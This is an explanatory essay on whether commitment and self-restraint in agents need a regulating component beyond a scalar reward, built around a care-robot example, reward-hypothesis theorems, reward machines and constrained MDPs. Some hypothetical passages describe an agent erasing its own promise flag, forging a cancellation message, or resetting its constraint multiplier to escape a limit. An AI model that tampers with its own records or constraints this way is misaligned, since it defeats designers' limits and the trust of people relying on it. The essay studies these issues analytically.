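# Whether commitment and self-restraint need a separate regulating component in agent design

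## What is the dispute about?

In both artificial intelligence and the philosophy of action, an agent is anything that chooses what to do based on what it observes. Besides competence, people want an agent they rely on to show self-restraint, which means sometimes holding back from what attracts it at the moment, and commitment, which means doing later what it undertook to do earlier. Researchers disagree about what an agent must contain to behave this way. Some hold that an agent that maximises a single number, its reward, will restrain itself and keep its commitments whenever doing so increases that reward. Others hold that the design needs a regulating component, a part separate from the agent's drives or reward that can hold back or override what they favour.

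Suppose a care robot works in a block of flats, and its user rates its work through the afternoon. At four o'clock its battery is low, and it has just told a neighbour that it will bring her medicine at five. The neighbour's daughter, who would otherwise have come over, has stayed at work. At half past four the user asks the robot to read him another chapter of a novel. Reading it would earn a good rating but drain the battery. If the robot goes to its charger instead, it shows self-restraint. At ten to five, when the battery is full enough, the user asks again. If the robot now leaves with the medicine because it said at four that it would, it keeps a commitment.

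The robot has two drives, or sources of motivation, each with its own standard of success. The standard is the battery level for one and the user's ratings for the other. The promise is harder to treat as a drive, because no such measure in the robot changes as five o'clock approaches unless a designer adds one.

### Adding up rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. Designers usually combine all of an agent's drives into a scalar reward, a single number that the agent receives at each step and whose accumulated total it is meant to maximise. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* describes this approach in a demanding system, the control of hot plasma inside an experimental fusion device. The researchers scored how close each of several quantities was to its target, on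 a scale from 0 to 1, and combined the scores into one reward. The robot's designer could treat battery level and ratings in the same way, and add a term for medicine that arrives on time.

A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation, possibly at random with set probabilities. Researchers mostly study policies within a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards in which the present state contains all the information that matters for the future. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example similar to the care robot. A recycling robot chooses at each step whether to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home and recharge. It bases this choice only on whether its battery is high or low. Searching collects the most cans, which earn the robot its reward, but it drains the battery, and the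 robot is penalized if it runs flat while searching and has to be rescued. Besides the battery level, the care robot's state would have to include the time, the robot's position and, if the promise is to count, the fact that the robot made it.

Discounting gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives *k* steps from now counts for γ^*k* times its face value, and the return is the sum

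*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Suppose it is half past four and the robot has three steps left before five. If it keeps reading, it earns 2 at each step, and then the battery dies with the medicine still downstairs. If it charges, it earns 0 now, 0 while it climbs to the third floor, and 10 on delivery. With γ = 0.9, reading returns 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42 and charging returns 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the robot charges. With γ = 0.5, reading returns 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 and charging returns 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so it keeps reading.

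In the first case the robot forgoes what a present drive favours for the sake of a later good, which is all that self-restraint means here. It does so because one sum is larger than the other, without any part that restrains the drive. This is the simplest argument against a separate component. It is a good argument, though a limited one, because it depends on the value of 10 that the designer assigned to delivery.

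### Restraint, commitment and precommitment

The robot can restrain itself without any commitment, for example if it has promised nothing and charges only so that it can cook dinner later. It can also keep a commitment without restraint, as when the user has fallen asleep by ten to five and so no present drive opposes the delivery. The hard case requires both, because the earlier commitment and the present drive favour different actions.

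A commitment settles what the agent will do unless a set condition releases the agent, such as the neighbour calling to say that she has found some pills. Commitments are valuable largely because other people can act on them. *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* points out that credible commitments keep behaviour predictable while desires and interests fluctuate, so others become willing to do things they would otherwise not do. The daughter stayed at work for this reason. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, ask whether one would rather have dinner with somebody who promises to come or with somebody whose attendance depends on how much they want dinner and how much they hate the traffic. A robot that will deliver only if delivery still scores best at ten to five is like the second guest, and the daughter could reasonably want a firmer assurance.

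Precommitment is an action that removes or penalises a future option, so that no restraint is needed when the time comes. Ulysses did this by having his crew tie him to the mast, and the robot could do it by disabling its reading function at four and restoring it at six. In *Conquering the inner couch potato* (Studer, Koch and colleagues, 2018), participants who could remove a small, effort-free reward from their options in advance reached the large, effortful reward more often. *Restricting Temptations* compared precommitment with willpower directly. With the same rewards and delays, people chose the larger, later reward more often when they could bind themselves beforehand than when they had to resist, and the more impulsive participants were more likely to benefit. So an agent that keeps its appointments may have little capacity for resisting temptation and may only be good at foreseeing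 its own lapses.

### The two poles

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the boldest case for reward. It argues that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent in its environment. In its example, a kitchen robot is rewarded only for cleanliness, but to earn that reward it must tell dirty utensils from clean ones, remember where things are, and follow conversation well enough to predict the next mess. If promise-keeping is an ability of this sort, the hypothesis covers it too. The reward is a scalar, as *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) establishes before disputing that one number can adequately represent conflicting objectives. Silver and colleagues also distinguish their claim from the older reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be written as a cumulative scalar reward.

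Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, holds the opposite view, that intentions are distinct states of mind and can't be replaced by any combination of desires and beliefs, because people settle in advance on plans that then guide what they do. He points out that someone can rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one, but that it would be irrational to intend both. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies the distinction to current AI agents, arguing that a system does not become more of an agent just by being able to do more things.

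Bratman rejects the reduction of intention to desire and belief, but Sinhababu (2013) defends it in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*. *For a science of layered mechanisms* treats an intention as a goal in its final stage of processing, when it drives action or is ready to, rather than as a separate kind of thing.

The two positions may not contradict each other. Silver and colleagues study the problem that an agent has to solve and expressly leave the agent's nature aside, while Bratman describes what goes on inside a creature that plans. An agent could maximise reward by using stored intentions, in which case both would be right. The standard mathematics does not settle the question either. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) complain that the field has a canonical model of the environment, the MDP and its variants, but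 none of the agent. A real disagreement appears only when someone says which component they mean and what it is needed for.

### Four candidates for the component

The most familiar candidate is a record of commitments, a store that holds entries such as "medicine, third floor, five o'clock" and narrows what the agent considers next. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes how prior intentions rule out conflicting options, which leaves the agent fewer alternatives to weigh. With this entry stored, the robot at ten to five is choosing between the lift and the stairs and no longer weighs delivering the medicine against reading. A critic may object that the state of an MDP can already contain the fact that the robot made a promise, so the model already includes a record. But a policy may treat that fact as one consideration among many, and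 on Bratman's side of the argument, a stored fact is a commitment only if it limits further deliberation.

A designer might instead want a second standard that no amount of the main reward can outweigh, such as a rule that the battery must never fall below 10 per cent, however good the ratings. Abel and colleagues list constraints among the objectives that researchers should consider alongside ordinary reward maximisation. In a constrained MDP, which makes the idea precise, the agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected totals of others above set thresholds. Giving each drive its own reward does not guarantee this. *Evolving Robust Policy Coverage Sets in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* describes agents that receive a vector of rewards, which a function then combines according to the user's preferences. If that function is a weighted sum, enough good ratings can still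 outweigh a flat battery.

Other proposals concern a control process that acts on the choosing itself. This may be an arbitrator that decides which drive controls the next action or how to combine the drives' votes. It may also be a rule for when the agent may reopen a decision. The robot, for example, might do so only if the neighbour cancels or the lift breaks down. For people, *The Compass of Commitment* argues that forming an intention is not enough, and that holding it steady against conflict relies on mechanisms such as inhibition and the suppression of interference. The paper acknowledges that most experiments on these mechanisms did not study commitment, so the connection is plausible but not established.

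The most demanding candidate is a second-order attitude, a preference or policy about which of one's own drives should govern action, as in Harry Frankfurt's account of second-order desires. A robot with such an attitude might turn down its drive to please, if it could adjust its own drives. The battery rule also limits that drive, but it involves no judgment about whether the drive should govern action.

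An agent can easily have one of these four without the others, so an argument that agents need one doesn't show that they need the other three. For example, a calendar that the agent never checks records commitments without controlling what the agent does, and a cut-off switch enforces a limit without recording any promise.

### Three senses of "need"

The word "need" hides a similar ambiguity. To say that an agent needs a separate component may be to answer any of these questions:

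1. *To express the behaviour.* Is there a scalar reward whose best policy shows the restraint or keeps the commitment, or does every such reward fall short?
2. *To learn or compute it.* Can an agent with limited time, memory and experience arrive at that policy without the component?
3. *To explain it in people.* Does human restraint or commitment come from such a component, or do desires and beliefs suffice?

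For a fixed behaviour the question of expression can have a very cheap answer. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives the recipe. Take any policy that names one action for each state, with no memory beyond the state. Pay the agent +1 whenever it takes the named action and −1 whenever it does anything else. The best policy under this reward is the one the designer started from. So if the state records the promise, some scalar reward makes the robot deliver at five, and in this sense it needs nothing further. (The same paper shows that the answer changes when a "goal" means a set of preferences over outcomes: an additive reward then suffices only if the preferences meet an extra condition.)

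The recipe's obvious weakness is that the designer must already know the right action in every state to write the reward down, and so has no use for learning. Silver and colleagues grant that a reward chosen for the purpose can encode any behaviour. Their hypothesis is much stronger, that abilities arise while the agent pursues a reward for something else. The robot that would illustrate it is rewarded only for charge and ratings but comes to keep its promises anyway.

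A different difficulty is that a small processor may be unable to find the best policy, even though, as Abel and colleagues recall, every MDP has at least one that depends on the present state alone. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) says that an agent with intentions can avoid a complex computation each time a new decision comes up. If the robot replans its whole afternoon whenever the user speaks, the medicine may arrive late, at twenty past five, even if the robot's reward is flawless. A separate component that was superfluous for expressing the behaviour can therefore still be useful for saving computation, though it may not be needed, since there may be other ways to do so.

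An observer can also identify commitment in an agent without knowing how the agent works. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines commitment for MDP agents using a score called the intention quotient. An agent is committed to a goal if the score stays high from some point on and falls markedly only when the agent believes it has reached the goal or that the goal is no longer feasible. A robot could pass this test without storing any intention, so passing would tell us about the robot's behavior but not about how people stay committed.

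The most direct evidence about people comes from experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Participants steered a figure across a two-dimensional map to either of two equally desirable restaurants. They were told to use as few steps as possible, and the instructions did not mention intention or commitment. At critical moments, an unexpected drift made the restaurant they had been heading for the worse choice. People tended to persist with it, whereas an agent that simply maximised expected reward over both destinations would have switched. They also avoided paths that kept both restaurants open, as if to bind themselves to one. These results support the view that human intention is something beyond desire. They do not show that a good robot should have it, since commitment in these games could make participants take extra steps. They also do not rule out every reward-based explanation. People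 may also be trying to avoid the effort of replanning, and Cheng and colleagues themselves suggest that one function of intention may be to reduce computational load.

The answers can also differ in the opposite direction. If Sinhababu is right, human intentions are just desires paired with beliefs, and we can explain human promise-keeping without a further component. An engineer might still find that a robot with a slow processor reaches the third floor by five only if it has a calendar and a rule against reconsidering the plans in it.

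## Can a single reward express keeping a promise?

Rewarding the care robot for the right action in every state makes it deliver the medicine at five only if its state at five shows that it made a promise at four. The state may not show this, because the robot's sensors detect the time, the corridor and the battery level, which can be the same whether or not it promised the medicine. Whether a single reward can express keeping a promise therefore depends on what information the reward is allowed to use.

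Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis in 2004. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out to test a version in which "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a scalar signal that the agent receives. Sutton, Silver and two colleagues also made the stronger claim that reward is enough. They illustrate it with AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of 0 until the final step and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It found new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead, though no one had rewarded it for either.

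Sutton's claim fails if no reward ranks keeping a promise above breaking it in the right circumstances. The stronger claim could fail even if such a reward exists, because an agent pursuing an ordinary reward might never come to keep promises.

### When a preference fits a reward

Bowling and colleagues formalize "goals and purposes" as preferences over histories, and also over lotteries between histories, since chance affects what happens. A history is a finite sequence of transitions, and a transition, written *t*, is one observation together with the action the agent takes in response. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the histories it produces are always at least as good as the other's.

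Four conditions on such preferences come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed for economics:

1. *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries *A* and *B*, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity.* If *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* at least as good as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*.
3. *Independence.* Mixing *A* and *B* with the same chance of the same third lottery never changes which of them is better.
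4. *Continuity.* If *B* lies between *A* and *C* in the ranking, some mixture of *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.

A preference satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* that assigns each history a number so that the better lottery always has the higher expected number. But *u* scores a whole history at once, whereas a reinforcement learner receives its reward step by step. If the reward is Markov, each step's reward depends only on the latest transition. To express *u* as a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference.

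Write *t*·*A* for the lottery in which *t* happens first and *A* follows. The axiom says that every transition *t* has a number γ(*t*) between 0 and 1 for which the agent is indifferent between two lotteries:

- *t*·*A* with probability 1/(1 + γ(*t*)), and otherwise *B*;
- *t*·*B* with probability 1/(1 + γ(*t*)), and otherwise *A*.

The case γ(*t*) = 1 is the easiest to picture. Each lottery is then a fair coin toss between the two continuations, with *t* placed in front of one of them. The agent has to go through *t* half the time either way, and it does not care which continuation *t* comes before. Taking the expected utility of both sides and rearranging gives

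*u*(*t*·*A*) − *u*(*t*·*B*) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)].

An earlier event can therefore shrink the gap between two later courses of action, or close it, but can't turn it round.

The main theorem of Bowling and colleagues is that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward *r* and a discount γ such that *u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*) for every history *h*. One direction follows almost immediately from the equation above if we let *B* be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and call *u*(*t*) the reward for *t*. The discount can differ from one transition to the next, unlike the single γ in the usual textbook sum, so the theorem covers tasks that end, tasks with a constant discount and tasks with no discount. If a goal breaks the fifth axiom, no choice of discount will let a Markov reward express it.

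### A promise turns the gap round

Reduce the robot's afternoon to two choices. At four the neighbour asks for her medicine, and the robot agrees or declines. At five it goes or stays, and what it observes at five is the same in either case. The trip costs 2 in battery and wear. Staying costs nothing if the robot declined, since the daughter then brings the medicine herself, but it costs 5 if the robot agreed. With no discounting, the four histories have these utilities:

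| | go | stay |
|---|---|---|
| agree | −2 | −5 |
| decline | −2 | 0 |

After agreeing, going is better than staying by 3, so the equation becomes 3 = γ(agree) × [*u*(go) − *u*(stay)]. Since γ can't be negative, *u*(go) must be larger than *u*(stay). After declining, going is worse by 2, so −2 = γ(decline) × [*u*(go) − *u*(stay)], and *u*(go) must be smaller than *u*(stay). Both can't be true, so no Markov reward fits this preference. If we take the two utilities from an afternoon when the neighbour never appeared, with −2 for going and 0 for staying, then γ(agree) has to be −1.5, and a negative discount would count later losses as gains.

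Allowing discounts above 1 does not help. Bowling and colleagues prove that if γ(*t*) may take any non-negative value, the fifth axiom can be replaced by memorylessness, an older axiom from *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. Under memorylessness, if *A* is at least as good as *B*, it remains so whatever transition comes first, and the reverse also holds. This conflicts with the purpose of a promise, which is to change which of two later actions is better.

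Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already described a form of this obstacle in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In their setup, a designer ranks policies, or sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and then looks for a Markov reward whose values respect that ranking or sorting. They prove that in some environments, no such reward exists for some rankings or sortings. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. If both of these are optimal, then either action is optimal in either state, so the unacceptable policies, which take the same action in both states, are optimal too. Another example is closer to a commitment. An agent on a grid may move in any direction, provided that it always moves in the same one, but its position on the grid doesn't show which direction it chose.

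The two-choice afternoon is a case of the first example. Agreeing and going is acceptable, as is declining and staying. Agreeing and staying is a breach, and declining and going wastes a trip. With an ordinary fixed discount, a Markov reward assigns one number to the choice at four and another to the choice at five. The acceptable and unacceptable pairs of policies each contain all four choices once, so the two pairs must have the same total value. In the table, the acceptable pair totals −2 + 0 = −2 and the unacceptable pair totals −5 − 2 = −7, so no such reward can produce these values.

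Abel and colleagues tested how often a set of acceptable policies has no Markov reward. They drew 200 random sets for each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some of the sets had no such reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to the tasks people want done, so the experiment mainly shows that the counterexamples are not isolated cases. Their algorithm may be more useful in practice. Given a finite environment and a set of acceptable policies, it finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If none exists, the designer has reason to suspect that the robot's state leaves out something the task depends on.

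### Two repairs

One repair lets the reward look at the whole past. If *h* is the history so far and *t* the new transition, pay

*r*(*t*; *h*) = *u*(*h*·*t*) − *u*(*h*).

Each instalment is the change in utility from the latest step. Adding the instalments cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the utility of the full history. If agreeing and declining are worth 0 in themselves, the robot receives −5 for staying after it agreed and 0 for staying after it declined, as the table requires. The same formula works for any preference that meets the first four axioms.

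The formula may need a lot of memory. Bowling and colleagues point out that it in general requires a complete record of the past, so an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute it. With ten possible observations and five actions, there are 50 possible transitions at each step and 50⁸, or about 39 trillion, possible eight-step histories. This growth in the number of histories is one reason Abel and colleagues confined their study to Markov rewards.

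For a promise, most of that record is irrelevant, so a simpler fix is to add to the observation a flag that is on while a promise is outstanding and off otherwise. Staying with the flag on is now a different transition from staying with it off, so a Markov reward can assign −5 to the first and 0 to the second, with −2 for a trip in both cases. Agreeing no longer reverses any preference, because going was already better than staying whenever the flag was on.

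The axioms apply to every sequence of transitions, including one in which the robot declines to promise but the flag is up anyway. A Markov reward can fit only if the preference treats that sequence as one with a promise. The reward therefore depends on the flag, whether or not the robot actually promised.

The robot also has to be able to see the flag. Bowling and colleagues allow for goals defined on what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes. A designer could therefore hide the flag and still give the correct reward to a robot that doesn't know whether a promise is outstanding. The reward would express the promise just as well, but the robot couldn't act on it. Suppose the robot agreed on half of all afternoons. Without seeing the flag, it averages −2 if it always goes, −2.5 if it always stays, and something in between if it mixes the two at random. A robot that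 sees the flag goes on half the afternoons, stays on the others, and averages −1.

### Reward machines

A single flag can handle one promise. The reward machine is a general form of this flag. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment. It has a starting state, a rule for changing state when certain events occur, and a rule for the reward given in each state. A labelling function translates what has just happened in the environment into these events.

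Their running example is an agent that fetches coffee in an office. The machine stays in its first state until the agent picks up the coffee, then moves to a second state, where it gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the office. If the agent steps on a decoration along the way, the episode ends with no reward. Reaching the office therefore gives a reward of 1 if the agent fetched the coffee first and 0 otherwise. The reward is Markov in the pair of location and machine state, but not in the agent's location alone.

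A machine for the care robot's promise needs two states, which we can call *free* and *owing*:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | robot agrees to deliver | owing | 0 |
| free | robot makes the trip | free | −2 |
| free | five o'clock passes with no trip | free | 0 |
| owing | neighbour cancels | free | 0 |
| owing | robot makes the trip | free | −2 |
| owing | five o'clock passes with no trip | free | −5 |

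The fourth row is the release condition that any commitment has. A policy for this robot assigns an action to each pair of environment state and machine state, as *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also defines it. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the environment and the machine together form an ordinary MDP with more states, in which every policy earns the same expected return as before. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as keeping enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so that standard learning algorithms apply.

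A finite machine can distinguish histories by patterns that regular expressions describe, such as "agreed, and since then neither delivered nor released", but it can't count without an upper bound. If a robot serves a block of forty flats and owes each flat at most one trip, forty-one states are enough to record how many trips it owes. No finite machine would be enough if there were no limit on the trips the robot could owe and it had to make exactly as many as it had promised. A stack could keep that count, and pushdown reward machines are named after automata that have one.

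### What the flag adds, and what it leaves out

The flag is not a regulating component, because it doesn't hold back or override anything the reward favours. When the flag is up, the robot picks the larger of −2 and −5 by the same procedure it uses to decide when to charge. The flag could also be outside the robot, such as a note on the neighbour's door, if the camera could read it at five. The theorem is therefore a reason to give the robot access to its past, but not a second evaluator.

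Goals that don't involve commitment can also require memory. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second 0 or 1. If the designer penalises variation in the total heavily enough, the best choice is the opposite of the first number. The agent has to remember that number to make the choice, although it has promised nothing. This goal also breaks the fifth axiom, and adding the missing information to the state repairs it in the same way. The failure of the fifth axiom is therefore not evidence for a special faculty of commitment.

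Someone who believes in such a faculty can fairly reply that a record is of little use if the agent can erase it. Suppose the robot has one more action at five, which lowers the flag without penalty. Lowering the flag and staying is worth 0 and going is worth −2, so the robot lowers the flag every time. The reward is still Markov, and the robot still maximises it perfectly. If lowering the flag carries a penalty of *c*, the robot makes the trip only when *c* is greater than 2.

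Rather than set a price, the designer can arrange for the flag to come down only after events that the robot can't produce at will. In a reward machine this depends on the labelling function. Suppose it recognises a cancellation by a message in the robot's inbox, and the robot is able to write messages to its own inbox. The fourth row of the table then becomes a free exit. So promise-keeping requires memory that is protected against its owner. The protection is a restriction on what the robot can do, comparable to a lock, and it involves no judgment about what the robot should do. (Whether an agent should also protect its stored intentions against its own second thoughts is a separate matter.)

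Even with a protected flag, the reward only includes a penalty for breaking the promise, and a high enough rating can outweigh it. If the user's rating for another chapter is worth 4 and the penalty is 5, staying to read is worth 4 − 5 = −1, which beats the −2 for the trip. A designer who wants no rating ever to outweigh the promise needs a limit, which can violate independence or continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies the case without continuity, where utilities become ordered lists of numbers.

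People may also want something from a committed agent that extra memory does not supply. In another example from Abel and colleagues, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can rank one above the other, since they always collect the same rewards. The same would be true of two care robots in a block where nobody ever asks for anything, even if one would keep a promise and the other would break it. Bowling and colleagues assume that nobody prefers one to the other, because the two produce identical histories. The daughter, deciding which robot to rely on, might reject that assumption, since she cares what the robot would do if her mother asked. I think her objection shows a limit of reward as a description of what we value. But it doesn't follow that her robot needs another component, and a designer can avoid the problem by training the robots in a block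 where neighbours do ask.

### Is the repaired hypothesis trivial?

If a reward may depend on the whole history, the hypothesis seems to have no counterexamples. Bowling and colleagues remark that it then "trivially" holds, given the first four axioms. The designer can include enough of the past in the state to describe whatever the robot ought to do about promises as reward maximisation. An objector will say that we learn nothing about promises from this.

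This complaint is right about explanation. To compute *r*(*t*; *h*), the designer must already know which histories are better, so she can't use the formula to explain why a kept promise is better than a broken one. Abel and Ho (2026) accept something similar in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, where they compare reward to the syntax of a language and preference to its meaning. On their view, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same ordering. Adding memory allows a reward function to express more preferences, but the designer must still supply the preference.

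The repaired hypothesis still excludes some goals from those a reward can express, because it keeps the first four axioms, which people dispute. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues question completeness because values such as happiness and justice may not be comparable. Promises can raise the same doubt. Someone who has promised the same evening to two friends may find neither promise worse to break, yet not be indifferent, since a small gift to one friend would not settle which promise to break. No utility function can represent that attitude, however much of the past it takes into account.

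The amount of memory also matters. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines preferences relative to a chosen system of states, of which the full history is only one option. Whether a goal is Markov therefore depends on how the state is described, and a designer can look for the smallest description that works. One promise needs only a single bit, whereas the general formula might have to distinguish trillions of histories. No finite machine can keep an unlimited tally of debts. Neither result follows from the definition of reward. On computation, Abel and Ho list temporal logic, which reward machines often represent, as a goal language that is more expressive than Markov reward but still allows dynamic programming, the standard step-by-step method for computing a best policy.

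None of this settles the claim that reward is enough. The impossibility result does not refute it, because Silver and colleagues let the environment, which issues the reward, respond to the whole history, and let the agent act on as much of its history as it can remember. The repairs do not support the claim either, because in both a designer who wanted promises kept wrote the penalty of 5 into the reward. The stronger claim requires promise-keeping to arise from a reward for charge and ratings alone.

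Silver and colleagues argue that a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger must develop social intelligence, and the social skill they mention is bluffing about where it has hidden its nuts. The squirrel would learn to be honest or deceitful depending on which kept it fed. This suggests that the care robot would learn to bring the medicine at five as promised only if breaking its word eventually lowered its charge or ratings.

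## Can a single reward express a limit that must not be traded away?

A high enough rating can outweigh any fixed penalty, so the care robot's designer may prefer a limit, such as never letting the battery drop below 10 per cent.

A rule that a robot must never do something applies on every occasion. Other limits apply to an average, such as a rule that the robot may be late for at most one delivery in a hundred. A large enough penalty can often enforce the first kind of limit, but there may be no fixed penalty that leads the robot to the best behaviour the second kind allows.

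### Limits on averages

A constrained MDP has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP, but several reward functions *r*₀, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ. For a policy π, let *V*ᵢ(π) be the expected discounted total of *r*ᵢ when the starting state comes from a fixed distribution. The problem is to

maximise *V*₀(π) subject to *V*ᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for *i* = 1, …, *n*,

where the designer chooses each threshold θᵢ.

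Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses a model with two states, left and right, to show how optimising under a constraint differs from maximising a single reward. The agent can stay in the left state or move right, but it can't leave the right state.

| | *r*₀ | *r*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| stay on the left | 0 | 0 |
| move from left to right | 1 | −1 |
| stay on the right | 1 | 1 |

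The care robot would face a similar choice if "left" were an afternoon with a low battery, moving right meant reading aloud anyway, and afternoons with a full battery earned it some credit. Suppose that γ = 0, so only the first step counts, that the threshold for *r*₁ is 0, and that the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75. If it stays there with probability *p*, then

*V*₀ = 0.75(1 − *p*) + 0.25 = 1 − 0.75*p*

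*V*₁ = −0.75(1 − *p*) + 0.25 = 0.75*p* − 0.5.

The limit requires *p* to be at least 2/3. Since *V*₀ falls as *p* rises, the best policy stays with probability exactly 2/3 and earns 0.5.

Now let the designer replace the limit with a weighted sum, *r*₀ + λ*r*₁. Its expected value is 1 − 0.5λ + 0.75(λ − 1)*p*, which leaves three cases:

- If λ is below 1, the agent always moves. It earns 1 on *r*₀ but violates the limit, with *V*₁ = −0.5.
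- If λ is above 1, the agent always stays on the left. It keeps the limit but earns only 0.25.
- If λ is exactly 1, every policy scores 0.5, including the one that always moves.

So no fixed weight singles out the right policy. No other reward on these two states does either, because each one either favours one of the two actions on the left or makes the agent indifferent to *p*. Szepesvári explains that a single reward always has a deterministic policy among its best, but the best policy under a limit may have to randomise.

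A weight of 2 keeps the agent within its limit. In a finite environment, a large enough weight always does this if some policy can meet the limit, because such a weight makes the agent put *r*₁ first. But the single reward does not express the instruction to earn as much as the limit allows, and in this example the agent earns only half of what it could have as a result.

It is also doubtful whether this agent treats its limit as something it must not trade away. On a third of its starts on the left, it moves and gets −1 on *r*₁, which it offsets with gains from starts on the right. A limit on an expected total allows this, and the agent does it as much as the limit permits. The right amount of restraint also depends on how often the agent starts on each side. If it started on the left nine times in ten, it would have to stay there with probability 8/9.

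A designer may also dislike the randomness, which Szepesvári says raises questions of accountability in applications such as self-driving cars. But if the designer allows only deterministic policies, even finding out whether any of them meets the thresholds is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on all large problems.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Instead of fixing λ in advance, the designer can let it respond to the agent's behaviour. In this role λ is called a Lagrange multiplier, and a simple procedure for adjusting it has four steps:

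1. Set λ to 0 and find the best policy for *r*₀ + λ*r*₁.
2. Measure *V*₁ under that policy.
3. If *V*₁ is below its threshold, raise λ in proportion to the shortfall. If it is above, lower λ in proportion to the surplus, but never below 0.
4. Find the best policy for the new λ, and repeat.

In the two-state example, suppose λ rises each round by 0.6 times any shortfall and falls by 0.6 times any surplus. At first the agent always moves, leaving a shortfall of 0.5, so λ climbs by 0.3 a round from 0 to 1.2. At 1.2 the agent switches to always staying. The surplus is then 0.25, so λ drops by 0.15 a round, to 1.05 and then 0.9, where the agent moves again and λ returns to 1.2. From then on the agent repeatedly stays for two rounds and moves for one. Its policy is wrong in every round, but the average of its policies over this cycle stays with the correct probability, 2/3.

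The rule that changes λ is a regulating component in the sense relevant to this dispute, because it is separate from *r*₀, has its own standard (the threshold), and restrains behaviour that *r*₀ rewards.

If the designer wants the policy itself to settle down, and not just its average, Szepesvári argues that λ must change much faster than the policy. In his very simple simulation, with one state and two actions, the policy settled at the right mixture when λ was the faster of the two, and kept swinging between its extremes when the policy was faster. He says nearly all papers using two speeds make the policy faster. He also says he has not seen a complete analysis of his own method.

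### Restraint as a game between two players

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, generalise the idea of averaging. They describe behaviour by *d*, a list of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and a goal by a convex function *f*(*d*) that the agent should minimise. Both constrained MDPs and the goal of exploring every state as evenly as possible fit this description. They prove that for some such goals no fixed reward has the same best policies, again because a fixed reward always has a deterministic best policy and the goal may not have one.

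To get round this they rewrite the goal as

*f*(*d*) = max over λ of [λ · *d* − *f* *(λ)],

where *f* * is a function computed from *f*, called its Fenchel conjugate, and λ is now a list with one cost for each state and action. This turns the problem into a game. In every round a cost player looks at the earlier policies and chooses λ, and a policy player then looks for a policy that does well when the reward is −λ. For the policy player each round is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so any standard algorithm can take that role. With suitable algorithms for both players, the average policy approaches the solution, and after *K* rounds the remaining gap is at most proportional to 1/√*K*. Cutting that bound to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds.

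In the paper's theorem, a second player, the cost player, keeps changing the reward. Although the paper's title suggests that reward is enough, someone who favors separate components could cite the same theorem as support, since the cost player could count as one.

However, the designer can discard the cost player once learning is over and keep the averaged policy, which stays on the left two times in three. The finished agent then respects its limit with no regulator running, as long as the environment stays the same. If the environment changed so that the agent started on the left nine times in ten, the old policy would give *V*₁ = −0.9/3 + 0.1 = −0.2, and an agent without a regulator would keep breaking its limit.

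### Putting the multiplier into the state

A defender of the single reward can reply, as with promises, by enlarging the state. Abel and colleagues accept that their impossibility results come from restricting the reward to the given states. If the state also contains the current value of λ, then *r*₀ + λ*r*₁ depends only on the present state and action, so it is a Markov reward. The designer can train one policy for all values of λ and keep updating λ while the agent works. In the two-state example, this policy moves if λ is below 1 and stays if λ is above 1, without needing randomness.

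This works only if the agent treats λ as given. If it could reset λ to 0, it would do so on the left and then move, earning 1 instead of nothing, just as the care robot would lower its own flag. A start on the right is worth 1 + λ, so an agent that can predict how λ responds also has some incentive to break the limit now and earn more reward later. Maximising total reward in the enlarged problem is therefore not quite the same as solving the original one.

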